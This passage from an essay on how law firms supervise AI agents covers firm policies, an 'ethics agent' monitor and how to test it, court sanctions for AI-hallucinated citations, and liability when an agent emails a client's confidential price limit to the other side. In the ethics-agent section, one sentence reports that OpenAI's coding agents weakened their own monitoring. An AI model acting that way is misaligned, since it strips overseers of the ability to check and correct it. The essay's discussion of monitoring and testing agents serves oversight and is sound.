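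A policy for the twelve-lawyer firm might look like this:

| Subject | What the policy requires | How the partners test it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Staff put client information only into the approved agent | Ask staff anonymously what they used last week |
| Responsibility | Each of the agent's three jobs has a named lawyer and a deputy | Send a false alert and time the response |
| Training | New users must find planted errors in a lease summary and a draft email | Repeat the exercise every year with new errors |
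| Records | The file shows the tool, date, task, output and checks | Compare five files a month with the system's own logs |
| Updates | The named lawyer repeats the firm's tests after a change of model | Compare the date of the last test with the date of the update |
| Errors | Anyone can stop the agent, and reports go to a partner who does not run it | Ask about near misses if nobody has reported anything for months |

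Having staff look for planted errors is better training than a lecture because it shows the partners who can review an agent's work. A paralegal who approves outgoing emails may spot a wrong name but not a wrong statement of law. Alabama's bar warns of this risk when a lawyer leaves AI entirely to staff. The firm's policy could let the paralegal approve requests for basic facts but require a lawyer to review any reply that discusses the law or a deadline.

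The firm also needs to know whom the intake agent turns away. The State Bar of California warns that using AI to screen clients may produce unlawful bias, and that several agents working together can make it worse. For example, the intake agent might treat an email in broken English as less urgent than a fluent one about the same problem. The firm can test for such bias by sending pairs of invented enquiries that differ only in the writer's name or fluency.

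The policy should also cover billing, because an associate who cannot record the time spent checking an agent's work has a reason to skip the check. Under Alabama's guidance, a lawyer whose agent drafts a brief in ten minutes may not charge for the four hours it would have taken by hand, but may charge for the time spent reviewing and correcting it. The AI subscription is normally overhead. California lets lawyers pass on the cost of AI used for a particular matter if the fee agreement says so, but they need the client's informed written consent to add a markup.

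Alabama's guidance also reproduces ten "commandments" for legal agents, written by Steven Cordero and published by the law firm Akerman. One is that an agent shall accept prompts only from the attorney, and another is that it shall not hallucinate. A firm can restrict who gives the agent instructions, but it cannot stop hallucinations by forbidding them. Cordero acknowledges that such principles are not enough on their own. A firm's policy is more useful if it includes steps for people to follow when the agent gets something wrong.

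### A lawyer practising alone

Alabama's guidance recommends that a second lawyer or a senior paralegal review every AI-assisted brief. It applies equally to solo lawyers, who may have neither. In a solo practice, the same person chooses the agent, writes the policy, uses the agent and checks its work.

A lawyer who waits until the next morning to review an agent's draft will be less tired, but may still not notice that it omits a case the lawyer doesn't know. For an important brief, the lawyer could pay someone in the same field to spend two hours looking for missing cases. The lawyer would first have to check that the reviewer has no conflict of interest, and may need the client's consent to share the draft. The extra review would use up some of the time and money the agent saved, so it makes little sense for routine motions.

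Solo lawyers may have the most to gain from an agent that answers enquiries by itself, but they are the least able to supervise one. They have no deputy, so during a week-long trial an intake agent's alerts could go unread for hours while a prospective client's deadline passes. The safest arrangement is for the agent only to prepare drafts, and for the email system to send an automatic reply with the time when the lawyer will next read messages.

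### How many firms are ready

There is little survey evidence on how well firms manage AI. In an article for the D.C. Bar, Heidrick, who works for the software company 8am, reports that only 19% of firms call themselves "very prepared" for the changes generative AI will bring over the next five years. Among firms with more than 20 lawyers, 58% have adopted AI, but policies and training lag behind.

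A software company stands to benefit if firms feel unprepared. Feeling prepared is also different from having a policy, and neither percentage measures whether staff follow their firm's policies.

### Evidence from New South Wales

The best evidence that management duties change lawyers' conduct comes from Australia and predates generative AI. In 2001 New South Wales allowed law practices to become companies with outside shareholders. Each incorporated practice had to appoint a lawyer as a director and maintain "appropriate management systems". A director who failed to maintain these systems could lose the right to practise.

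*Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive* (Fortney and Gordon, 2012) explains that the legislation left this phrase undefined. The regulator worked with practitioners, an insurer and others to identify ten areas that often led to complaints, including negligence, delay, conflicts of interest and the supervision of staff. It then sent each newly incorporated practice a form on which the director rated the practice's systems in all ten areas. The form gave examples but let practices choose their own methods. Practices that admitted to falling short received advice and usually time to improve. The regulator could also audit practices, which gave directors some reason to answer honestly.

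*Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark, 2010) compared complaints before and after practices completed the form. According to Fortney and Gordon, the study covered 620 practices and found that the complaint rate fell by two-thirds. The fall may have been somewhat larger, because the *Annual Report 2008-09* (2009) of the regulator, the Office of the Legal Services Commissioner, puts the later rate at "well under one third" of the earlier one, in complaints per practitioner per year.

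After self-assessment, the incorporated practices also had a complaint rate about a third that of unincorporated practices. If both comparisons are right, the two groups started with roughly the same rate, which makes it less likely that the incorporated practices were simply more careful to begin with.

The study was observational, however. Practices chose whether to incorporate, and all that did had to assess themselves, so there was no comparison group that incorporated without self-assessment. The researchers' statistical checks suggested that incorporation alone did not explain the fall in complaints. But the self-assessment form came with the regulator's attention and the possibility of an audit, and the study cannot separate their effects. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary, and two of the three worked for the regulator. Complaints also mostly concern service that clients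 can see, such as slow replies, so they are a poor guide to how lawyers treat the courts.

Law practices' ratings of their own systems made no difference to complaints. Parker and colleagues concluded that the learning and changes prompted by self-assessment helped instead. However, an earlier study of 200 practices had found fewer complaints where practices reported high compliance, so it is not settled whether the ratings matter. Fortney and Gordon later surveyed 141 directors, most of them in practices with three to nine lawyers. When their firms first completed the self-assessment form, 84% reviewed their policies, 71% revised their systems or policies, and 47% adopted new ones. But only 40% of the directors invited took part, and the most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to reply.

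The twelve-lawyer firm would therefore probably gain more by working through its own questions about the agent than by downloading a model policy. Complaints are unlikely to show whether the policy works. A client who waits a month for a reply may well complain, but the buyer may not discover a missed termination clause for years, and a stranger whose email the agent mistook for advertising will never know what happened.

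*Office of Bar Counsel*, a column in Wyoming's bar journal, described efforts to adopt this kind of regulation in Colorado and Illinois. A state that already asks firms to assess themselves could easily add questions about agents, such as who can stop the agent and when the firm last tested it. The regulator could check the answers by sending a sample of firms an invented enquiry and seeing how their agents handled it.

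### Agents as ethics counsel

In *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, O'Grady and O'Grady (2025) propose that AI agents do some of this monitoring. Many large firms have an ethics counsel, usually a partner, who advises colleagues on matters such as conflicts of interest and fees. Small firms often cannot afford one, and no person can follow every step of every case.

An ethics agent might notice a problem that a lawyer has missed. In one example, a lawyer applies for asylum for a client but forgets to send the documents needed for biometric checks. The agent sees the application and reminds the lawyer in time. In another, it finds a meeting in the lawyer's calendar with a former employee of a company the client is suing, and warns that the lawyer may have to go through the company's own lawyers.

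O'Grady and O'Grady also expect an agent to avoid some human failings. A partner who could lose a large client may persuade themselves that a conflict of interest is harmless, while an agent has no income or reputation to protect. O'Grady and O'Grady accept that biased data or instructions could still distort an agent's advice, and that researchers need to test whether it makes better decisions. An agent can do harm even without self-interest, as when OpenAI's coding agents weakened their own monitoring.

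The immediate problem is false alarms. Suppose the intake agent takes 300 actions a day, or 6,000 in a month of 20 working days, and four of those 6,000 break a rule. If the ethics agent catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of proper actions, the firm will get about 300 false alarms a month and three or four real ones. Only one alert in 84 would be real, and the lawyer would soon stop reading them. If the ethics agent wrongly flagged only 0.5% of proper actions, about one alert in nine would be real, and a lawyer could reasonably check them.

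An ethics agent also needs access to nearly all of a firm's information. In one example it attends a confidential client meeting, and it has to search across clients' files to find conflicts of interest. A firm should deny its other agents this kind of access. The firm could reduce the risk of granting it to the ethics agent by letting that agent send alerts only to one designated lawyer and giving it no way to contact anyone outside the firm.

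Someone still has to supervise the ethics agent. O'Grady and O'Grady expect lawyers to remain individually accountable in the near term. They argue that this will become "unreasonable and impractical" once agents do most of the work, and that accountability could then move to the people who create the ethics agents and those who design the firm's workflows. One of them founded a legal technology company, so the proposal would place more responsibility on companies like that one. But a bar cannot discipline software makers who are not lawyers. Under the current rules, the firm's managers have to make reasonable efforts to see that the ethics agent works, as they do for any other system they choose.

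A third agent assigned to watch the second would itself need checking, so a person has to test the ethics agent, for instance by planting 20 violations a month, such as a draft email that promises a stranger she will win her case. Catching all 20 would not prove that the agent rarely misses a violation, because the sample is so small. The firm should also choose an ethics agent built on a different model from the agent it monitors, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. The firm should let the ethics agent block an action but never approve one in a lawyer's place. A lawyer could then still catch a violation the agent missed, but may check less carefully knowing that the agent has already checked.

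In a footnote, O'Grady and O'Grady credit the law professor Keith Swisher with the idea that state bars could offer their own ethics agent at little or no cost and protect from discipline lawyers who follow its advice. This would help solo lawyers most, and a bar could test one agent far more thoroughly than thousands of small firms could test their own. But lawyers would have to describe their clients' affairs, and sometimes their own mistakes, to the body that disciplines them. If the advice was wrong, the client could suffer without any lawyer having broken a rule. A bar could limit this risk by protecting only lawyers who gave the agent all the relevant facts and had no good reason to doubt its answer.

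## Holding someone responsible when supervision fails

When a lawyer fails to supervise AI properly, a judge can punish the lawyer, a regulator can discipline them and the client can sue. Each proceeding has its own test, so a lawyer can be held responsible for the same mistake in several proceedings or in none.

### Sanctions, discipline, malpractice and insurance

| Route | Who starts it | What they must show | Who pays |
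|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | The judge or the opponent | The lawyer broke a court rule or acted in bad faith | The lawyer or firm pays the court or the opponent |
| Professional discipline | Anyone can complain, and a regulator decides whether to bring charges | The lawyer broke a conduct rule | Often nobody, though the lawyer may lose their licence |
| Malpractice claim | The client | The lawyer was careless and this caused a loss | The lawyer, the firm or their insurer |
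| Insurance claim | The lawyer or firm | The policy covers the loss | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |

A court sanction usually comes first because the judge already has the faulty document. Under Rule 11, the judge asks whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed it, so honest ignorance is no excuse. Federal courts disagree about whether a judge who acts without a request from the opponent must also find something close to bad faith. Such a judge can fine the lawyer but cannot use Rule 11 to make the lawyer pay the opponent's legal fees.

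To discipline a lawyer, a regulator must prove a breach of the conduct rules. Most states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary lawsuit. Discipline protects future clients but seldom compensates the client who complained.

A client who wants compensation normally has to sue for malpractice. As Restrepo and colleagues explain, the client must prove a breach of the lawyer's duty, causation and damages. Causation can be the hardest to prove, because the client has to show that the outcome would have been better with a careful lawyer.

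Malpractice insurance typically covers careless legal work but not fines or court sanctions. Most states let lawyers practise without it, so a client who wins a claim against a small firm may still have trouble collecting.

### Lawyers punished for AI they did not use

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had made things worse by insisting that the cases were real. Since then, judges have also punished lawyers who did not know that anyone had used AI.

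The clearest example is the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in which five lawyers signed two faulty briefs. Only one of them had used ChatGPT. He belonged to a different firm from the lead lawyer, and among other things he had asked ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order in his client's favour. The main brief cited a case that did not exist, invented quotations and misdescribed real cases. The judge ruled that all five had violated Rule 11, because each had a duty to make a reasonable inquiry before signing and none had checked the citations. She set the penalties according to each lawyer's role:

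- The lawyer who used ChatGPT had to pay $5,000 and report himself to his state regulators. He also lost permission to appear in that court.
- The lead lawyer, who had read neither brief, had to pay $3,000.
- A senior colleague, who had not read them either and was on holiday abroad when they were filed, had to pay $3,000.
- The local lawyer, who had read both briefs but had not checked the citations, had to pay $1,000.
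- An associate, who had made small edits and had no instructions to check the law, received only a public reprimand.

The local lawyer was involved because out-of-state lawyers need a member of the Kansas court's bar to sign and file their papers. He had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but this time he noticed nothing wrong. His fine was lower partly because he accepted that checking was his job. He also volunteered not to act as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers for a year. The lead lawyer and his colleague argued that they had no reason to suspect AI, but the judge replied that they could have left their names off the papers.

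Other courts have divided the blame in similar ways. In *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case that the Kansas court cites, the judge imposed fines of $3,000 on the drafter, $2,000 on a lawyer of record who had not signed the filing, and $1,000 on a signer who had not reviewed it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming judge fined the drafter $3,000 and other lawyers $1,000 each for motions they had not received before filing.

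Senior lawyers have also tried to blame junior ones. Restrepo and colleagues cite *Smith v. Farwell* as an example of failed supervision. In that 2024 Massachusetts case, a senior lawyer blamed "interns" for fictitious citations. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) criticised a New York lawyer who had responded to invented citations by firing the new lawyer who used AI. The New York lawyer had not explained why she hadn't read the cases herself, or why she fired the new lawyer instead of treating the mistake as a lesson. She had also asked a local lawyer to sign and file the brief, which put him at risk of a sanction too.

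The person using the AI may even be the client. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. One of the clients may have helped generate them, but the court still faulted the lawyers for doing nothing to verify the citations.

These decisions are harsh on lawyers who trusted a colleague, but they make sense for court filings. A judge cannot tell which of five lawyers named on a brief read it. If a signature meant only that the signer trusted someone else, all five could sign without anyone having checked the brief.

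### When a policy protects the firm

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama spared the law firm Butler Snow punishment for false citations because the firm had tried to prevent them. A partner at the firm, which was defending a former state prisons chief, had added five false citations from ChatGPT to two motions. A second lawyer filed both motions without checking the additions. The head of the practice group let the second lawyer put his name on both, though he had not read one and had only scanned the other.

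The judge reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to their regulators. They also had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. The judge released the firm without sanction. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023, required written permission to use it for research and told them to check the results. After the mistake, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the lawyers' filings, and that firm found no more invented citations.

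In Kansas, the lead lawyer's firm had gone further and banned AI altogether, but this did not help him. He did not tell the court how the firm enforced the ban, and the ban did not cover the outside lawyer who had used ChatGPT. The judge ordered him to adopt procedures for ensuring accurate citations and to file a certificate describing them.

The two results differ partly because the courts relied on different legal authority. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about exchanging evidence, so the Alabama court had to use its inherent power to control its own proceedings. A sanction under that power requires bad faith or something equivalent, and a firm with sensible policies is unlikely to have acted in bad faith. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, so Butler Snow might have done worse if the false citations had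 appeared in an ordinary brief.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* in May 2025, a special master, a person appointed to help manage a case, made the plaintiff's law firms pay the defendants $31,100 in fees and costs, according to the Alabama order. A good policy may therefore not protect a firm, and it will do little for a supervising lawyer who ignores it.

### A Florida appeal with 46 hallucinations

The Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations had no co-counsel he could blame. In August, Rothstein-Youakim (2026) counted 31 in his amended opening brief and 15 in his reply in *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*. Most were statements attributed to real cases that did not contain them. After the bank's lawyers pointed out two of the misused cases, he cited more false authority in his reply.

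In January the court gave him four days to explain. He took more than a month to respond, and did so only after the court ordered him to tell his clients what was happening. The court fined him $1,000 for misusing AI and $500 for the late response, and referred him to the Florida Bar. He also had to pay the bank's legal fees for answering the false brief, and could not pass any of these costs on to his clients.

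The lawyer's clients would probably find it hard to win a malpractice claim over the hallucinations, because the court let him file corrected briefs, considered them and still rejected the appeal. They would have to show that a careful lawyer could have won with arguments their lawyer never made.

### Why Rule 5.3 hardly appears in these cases

The Kansas, Alabama and Florida courts did not punish anyone under Rule 5.1 or 5.3. Kansas relied on Rule 11, Alabama on inherent power, and Florida on its rules for appeals and signatures. The Kansas judge quoted the ABA's guidance on Rules 5.1 and 5.3 when she ordered the lead lawyer to change his firm's procedures, but she left it to state regulators to decide whether the lawyer who used ChatGPT had broken any conduct rules. The Florida court's referral mentioned competence and honesty towards the court, but not supervision.

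Judges have little need for the supervision rules when they have a signed document, because they can hold the signer responsible without investigating how the firm trained its staff.

No national count of discipline under Rule 5.3 appears to exist. Regulators have used the rule in the Washington cases about a check-kiting assistant and an overbilling office manager, but both cases concerned money and lawyers in solo practice. The nearest national figure is for malpractice claims. According to Fucile, ABA statistics since the mid-1980s have consistently classed 20% to 25% of these claims as administrative errors, such as deadlines missed because people in a firm misunderstood one another. An AI agent that copies dates into a calendar could cause the same kind of loss. But the figures cover clients' claims, including unsuccessful ones, and don't show how often a regulator blamed poor supervision.

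### What the number of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the most widely cited list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases listed worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last from Vaquill AI, which sells legal software. American courts decided 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves. The Florida court found 497 American cases involving lawyers on the list in August.

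The list grew by nearly 90 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and by about 150 a month in 2026. The monthly increase was roughly the same before and after May, so the growth may have stopped accelerating, but this is weak evidence because the figures show when cases were added to the list, not when lawyers filed the papers.

The Alabama judge took the growing number of cases as evidence that fines and embarrassment do not deter lawyers. If they did, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But the number of cases also depends on how many people use AI and how often someone catches an error. Suppose lawyers file a million AI-assisted papers in one year, one in 1,000 contains an invented case, and courts catch half of those. That produces 500 decisions. If lawyers file four million the next year, one in 2,000 contains an invented case, and courts still catch half, the number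 of decisions doubles to 1,000 even though the share of papers with an invented case has halved.

Better detection could also raise the count. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation because nobody has found a comparable number of cases from 2023 and 2024. The objection is reasonable, but few people have a reason to recheck citations in a lawsuit that ended two years ago.

Charlotin says that *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions about hallucinated material, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Other lists use different criteria. Lee's (2026) British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The counts show that hallucinated material persists despite sanctions and takes up a good deal of judges' time. To measure deterrence, researchers could check a random sample of 1,000 briefs every few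 months and see whether the share with false citations falls after courts increase the penalties.

Still, small fines probably don't deter much. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the four hours it takes to check a brief's 40 citations are worth $1,200. Suppose 5% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation and courts catch half of them. A lawyer who skips the check then has a 2.5% chance of a sanction, so a $1,500 fine has an expected cost of $37.50. The sanction would have to cost the lawyer more than $48,000 to outweigh the time saved.

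Most fines are much smaller than that. The Florida opinion lists fines from $1,000 to $15,000, although one Alabama lawyer had to pay $55,597 in an opponent's fees. Lawyers also care about their reputations and their clients, and those who bill by the hour can charge for checking. The temptation to skip checking is stronger for a lawyer who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings.

Removing lawyers from a case or referring them to a regulator may harm them far more than a fine would. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), a retired judge and a law professor, question in *Reasonable or Overreach?* whether sanctions as harsh as those in *Johnson v. Dunn* are justified when fake citations typically do little substantive harm. They want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. The Alabama judge in *Johnson* reasoned that the opponent and the court still have to spend time exposing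 the fakes, and that a lawyer whose legal point turns out to be right has just been lucky.

Catching more errors would probably be fairer than punishing a few lawyers severely. If courts caught every false citation in the example, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from $48,000 to $24,000. A court's filing system could look up every citation automatically and send back any brief that cites a case it can't find. But it would not catch most of the misused cases in the Florida appeal, so the lawyer would still have to read those.

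### The agent emails the wrong person

Court sanctions cover little of what an agent does outside a lawsuit. Suppose the twelve-lawyer firm's agent has summarized the buyer's leases, and a lawyer has added the highest price the buyer should pay. The agent then emails the document to the seller's lawyer. The seller already has the leases, but now knows how high it can push the price. No lawyer has signed anything and no judge is involved, so the conduct rules matter much more than sanctions.

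This table shows how Rule 5.3 would probably apply in three versions of the story, assuming that it covers AI agents at all.

| What happened | Paragraphs (a) and (b) | Paragraph (c) | The buyer's malpractice claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm had set no limits | Probably broken | Not broken, because nobody knew | Carelessness is easy to prove, but loss is harder |
| Limits that the firm had tested failed | Probably not broken | Not broken | Weak |
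| Limits failed, and a lawyer saw the log but did nothing | Perhaps broken by the lawyer who saw it | Broken, if the email's effects could still be reduced | Possible for any loss that quick action would have prevented |

In the first version, the firm connected the agent to its email and accepted the default settings. The partners had no measures in place, and the supervising lawyer made no reasonable effort to control the agent. A regulator would not have to show that anyone knew about the email. If the regulator thought Rule 5.3 covered only people, it could reach much the same result under Rule 1.6(c), which requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure.

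In the second version, the firm did what bar associations recommend. It vetted the supplier, named a lawyer to supervise the agent, blocked it from sending email and tested the block with invented files. At midnight the supplier installed a faulty update that removed the block. The agent sent the email two hours later, and the seller's lawyer read it before anyone at the firm was awake.

Perhaps nobody has broken Rule 5.3. The partners and the supervising lawyer made reasonable efforts, and nobody ordered the email, approved it or knew about it in time to act. The regulator probably can't rely on Rule 1.6(c) either, because under a comment to that rule, an accidental disclosure is not a violation if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

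A regulator could argue that the firm should have put the block in its own email system, where the supplier's update could not remove it. That may be right, and as more firms learn to do this, a firm that does not may have trouble showing that its efforts were reasonable. But the firm's own system could also fail, and some failures will happen to firms that met the standard, however high it is.

This seems acceptable for discipline, because taking away a lawyer's licence protects the public from careless or dishonest lawyers, and these lawyers were neither. Punishing them anyway would also give firms less reason to pay for tests, since the penalty would be the same whether or not they tested. But the buyer has lost something valuable and has done nothing wrong.

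In the third version, the block fails in the same way, but the supervising lawyer reads the log at half past seven, sees the email, and says nothing, hoping that nobody will notice. The lawyer should have immediately phoned the seller's lawyer to ask them to delete the email unread, then told the buyer. Model Rule 4.4(b) requires a lawyer who receives a document and should realise that it was sent by mistake to notify the sender promptly. Even if the seller's lawyer had already read the email, the buyer could still have changed its bargaining plan before the next meeting.

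If a paralegal had sent the email, this would clearly violate paragraph (c). With an agent, a regulator would first have to persuade a court that the paragraph covers the conduct of software. The regulator would be safer adding a charge under Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to keep clients informed. Neither charge depends on who caused the original mistake.

Because paragraph (c) requires knowledge, it also gives lawyers a reason not to open the log. A regulator could still use paragraph (b) to charge a lawyer who never read the log, but this is harder if the firm's policy doesn't say who must read it and when.

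### Whether malpractice law or the supplier fills the gap

Malpractice law is little help to the buyer in the second version, because the buyer has to prove that the firm was careless. Even in the first version, proving a loss could be difficult. Suppose the buyer hoped to pay $29 million, but the summary gave a maximum price of $30 million and the buyer ends up paying that. To recover the difference, the buyer has to prove that the seller would have accepted less without the email, and the seller holds much of the evidence for that.

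The buyer may be worse off than if a paralegal had made the mistake. Employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, however well they supervised them, so the firm would be liable if a paralegal carelessly attached the summary to the wrong email. An AI agent is not an employee, and the law does not treat software as careless. If no person at the firm or the supplier was at fault, the firm may not be liable for carelessness.

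Courts could close this gap by asking whether the email would have been careless if a paralegal had sent it. If so, the firm would compensate the buyer, and no lawyer would need to lose a licence. This seems fair, since the firm chose to use the agent and benefits from the time it saves. It would also stop a firm from reducing its liability by replacing a person with software. But it would be new to malpractice law, and a court might prefer to leave the change to the legislature.

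The supplier is an obvious one to sue in the second version because its update removed the block. But its contract is normally with the firm, so the buyer may have no right to enforce it. The firm could sue if the supplier had promised to keep the block working. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $24,000 and the buyer has lost $1 million, though, the firm would recover only 2.4% of the loss.

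The firm generally can't protect itself from the buyer in the same way. Model Rule 1.8(h) bars a lawyer from limiting future malpractice liability to a client unless the client has an independent lawyer for that agreement. A careless firm could therefore owe the buyer the full loss and recover very little from the supplier. Before buying an agent, the firm should try to negotiate a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality, though a firm of twelve may have little bargaining power.

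The buyer could also try to sue the supplier for making a defective product. Restrepo and colleagues write that courts have no settled doctrine of product liability for AI legal research. They point to *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court let claims about an algorithm's design go forward, as a sign that suppliers may become liable in future. But that case concerned a teenager's death, and courts are usually more reluctant to allow product liability claims for purely financial losses like the buyer's.

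Malpractice insurance does not automatically cover the client's loss either. A policy typically pays what the firm legally owes for its mistakes, so it pays nothing if the firm owes nothing. The firm could promise in its engagement letter to compensate clients for its agent's errors, even if no one was careless. But many policies exclude liability that a firm takes on only by contract, so the firm should ask its insurer before making that promise.

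## What other fields can take from the lawyers' rules

A law firm can follow all of its bar's recommendations and its AI agent can still harm a client, with nobody obliged to pay for the harm. Hospitals, brokerages and government offices face the same problem as they adopt AI. Their usual solution, similar to the lawyers' rules, is to have a person review the system's work and take responsibility for it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, but questions the assumption that it preserves accountability.

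### Why the rules look worth copying

The lawyers' rules place the duty to supervise on someone who can lose their licence, and that person cannot pass the duty on. In the Kansas patent case, blaming ChatGPT or a colleague did not help the lawyers. An official who reviews an algorithm's decisions may have no licence, and may not know that the agency regards them as the person responsible.

The duties also cover the whole job, from investigating the agent beforehand to controlling it while it works and checking what it produces. If each of these steps misses half of all faults, and they fail independently, only one fault in eight reaches the client. The true figure would be higher, because a firm that investigates carelessly probably checks carelessly too, but the three steps together would still catch more faults than one alone.

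The lawyers' rules place duties on managers as well as users. If a policy bound only users, a manager could assign someone 500 reviews a day and blame them for missing something. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make a law firm's partners responsible for the system that produced the workload. The fall in complaints in New South Wales suggests management duties can change how firms behave.

Finally, the standard can tighten without a new law, because "reasonable efforts" can require more as agents become more autonomous. California's bar already reads the duty of competence this way. But a firm may learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

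### Taking the blame for a machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person's disgrace protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A jammed valve let cooling water drain away, and the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, though the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

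In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic brakes that came with the car. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had apparently been streaming a television programme, so she bore some of the blame. But her job was to watch a machine that almost never required her to act, and Elish cites decades of research showing that people are bad at this.

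A lawyer reviewing a brief has much more control than the safety driver. The lawyer decides when to file it, can read every case it cites and can throw it away. The lawyers in Kansas who never read their briefs gave up control they had, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. The term would better describe a lawyer on call for an intake agent, who sees nothing unusual for six months and then has to understand a bad email within minutes.

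Rule 5.3 gives the lawyer on call some protection because it requires only reasonable efforts. Another field could easily copy the rule's personal responsibility but leave out that limit. Florida's court rule has no such limit for false citations, which is tolerable because a lawyer can look up a citation. It would be unfair to hold a nurse to the same standard for an AI's prediction about a patient, which the nurse can't look up.

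Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault rather than the operators. That is a good reason for any field to investigate before it punishes the person closest to the accident.

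*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a way to distinguish an accountable person from a scapegoat. An accountable person needs both "discretionary space and aversion to punishment", meaning freedom to decide and something to lose. A scapegoat, or person in a "moral crumple zone", has something to lose but no freedom to decide. An associate who cannot refuse a partner's order to approve an AI agent's work is close to that position.

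Clients can also limit a lawyer's freedom to decide against using AI. According to Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), many companies' in-house lawyers have said they will hire only law firms that use it. A firm that wants their business must still supervise the AI agents it uses.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place all responsibility on the people who configure an agent, and it favours strict liability, under which they pay for harm even if they were careful. It would also accept only records from the surrounding computer systems, not the agent's own explanation, as evidence of what the agent did. This evidence rule is sound, and a firm can adopt it without waiting for a new law.

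Strict liability would compensate the buyer whose price limit leaked after the supplier's midnight update. However, it could create another moral crumple zone, because a partner in a small firm can configure only the settings the supplier provides, and the supplier can change what those settings do. It would be fairer to let the client collect from the firm, and let the firm then recover from the supplier the share of the loss the supplier caused.

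### Reviewers who cannot do the job

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concludes that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect. It argues that requiring a reviewer can make matters worse, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame from the agency and the supplier to front-line staff when the tool fails.

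Workload is part of the problem. Green said the people who oversee Google's bans of Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). More time would not always help, though. For example, a judge has nowhere to look up whether a score correctly predicts that a defendant will commit another crime.

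Legal research is different because a lawyer can check a citation by reading the case. Green's criticism is therefore weaker for false citations than for omissions, which lawyers cannot easily find. Unlike a person whose benefits depend on a government algorithm, a lawyer may also decline to use an agent they cannot supervise, and the duty of competence arguably requires them to.

False reassurance is still a danger. A firm could truthfully tell clients that a lawyer reviews everything its agent writes, even if the lawyer spends only ten seconds on each email.

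Green wants institutions to do more of the oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

A law firm cannot reasonably ask the public to approve its software, but it can test its reviewers. Suppose the twelve-lawyer firm plants 20 bad replies among the intake agent's drafts and the reviewer catches 12. This suggests that review catches about 60% of such errors, although with so few drafts the true figure could be as low as 36% or as high as 81%. Even at 81%, the firm should not rely on the reviewer alone. Courts and publicly funded legal aid offices could also publish the results of such tests before they adopt an agent.

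Another weakness of the lawyers' rules is that they don't bind the developer who trains the agent. Techdirt notes that vendors who want to sell to lawyers will have to design products that lawyers can use within the rules. This pressure may work when a firm with 2,000 lawyers threatens to cancel a contract, but it is weaker when the customer has twelve lawyers or when customers cannot see the product's faults. Other fields should therefore combine professional duties with duties on developers.

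### What makes the rules workable in law

Legal practice has four features that help these rules work. The reviewer has a licence to lose, opponents and judges look for errors, the work is in writing, and the pace usually allows review. Other kinds of work may lack some of these.

| Work done by AI | Licence to lose | Who else looks for errors | Can a reviewer check it? | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
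| Court brief | Yes | The opponent and the judge | Mostly, by reading the cases | Usually days |
| Contract | Yes | The other side, which may stay silent | Mostly, though gaps are hard to see | Usually days |
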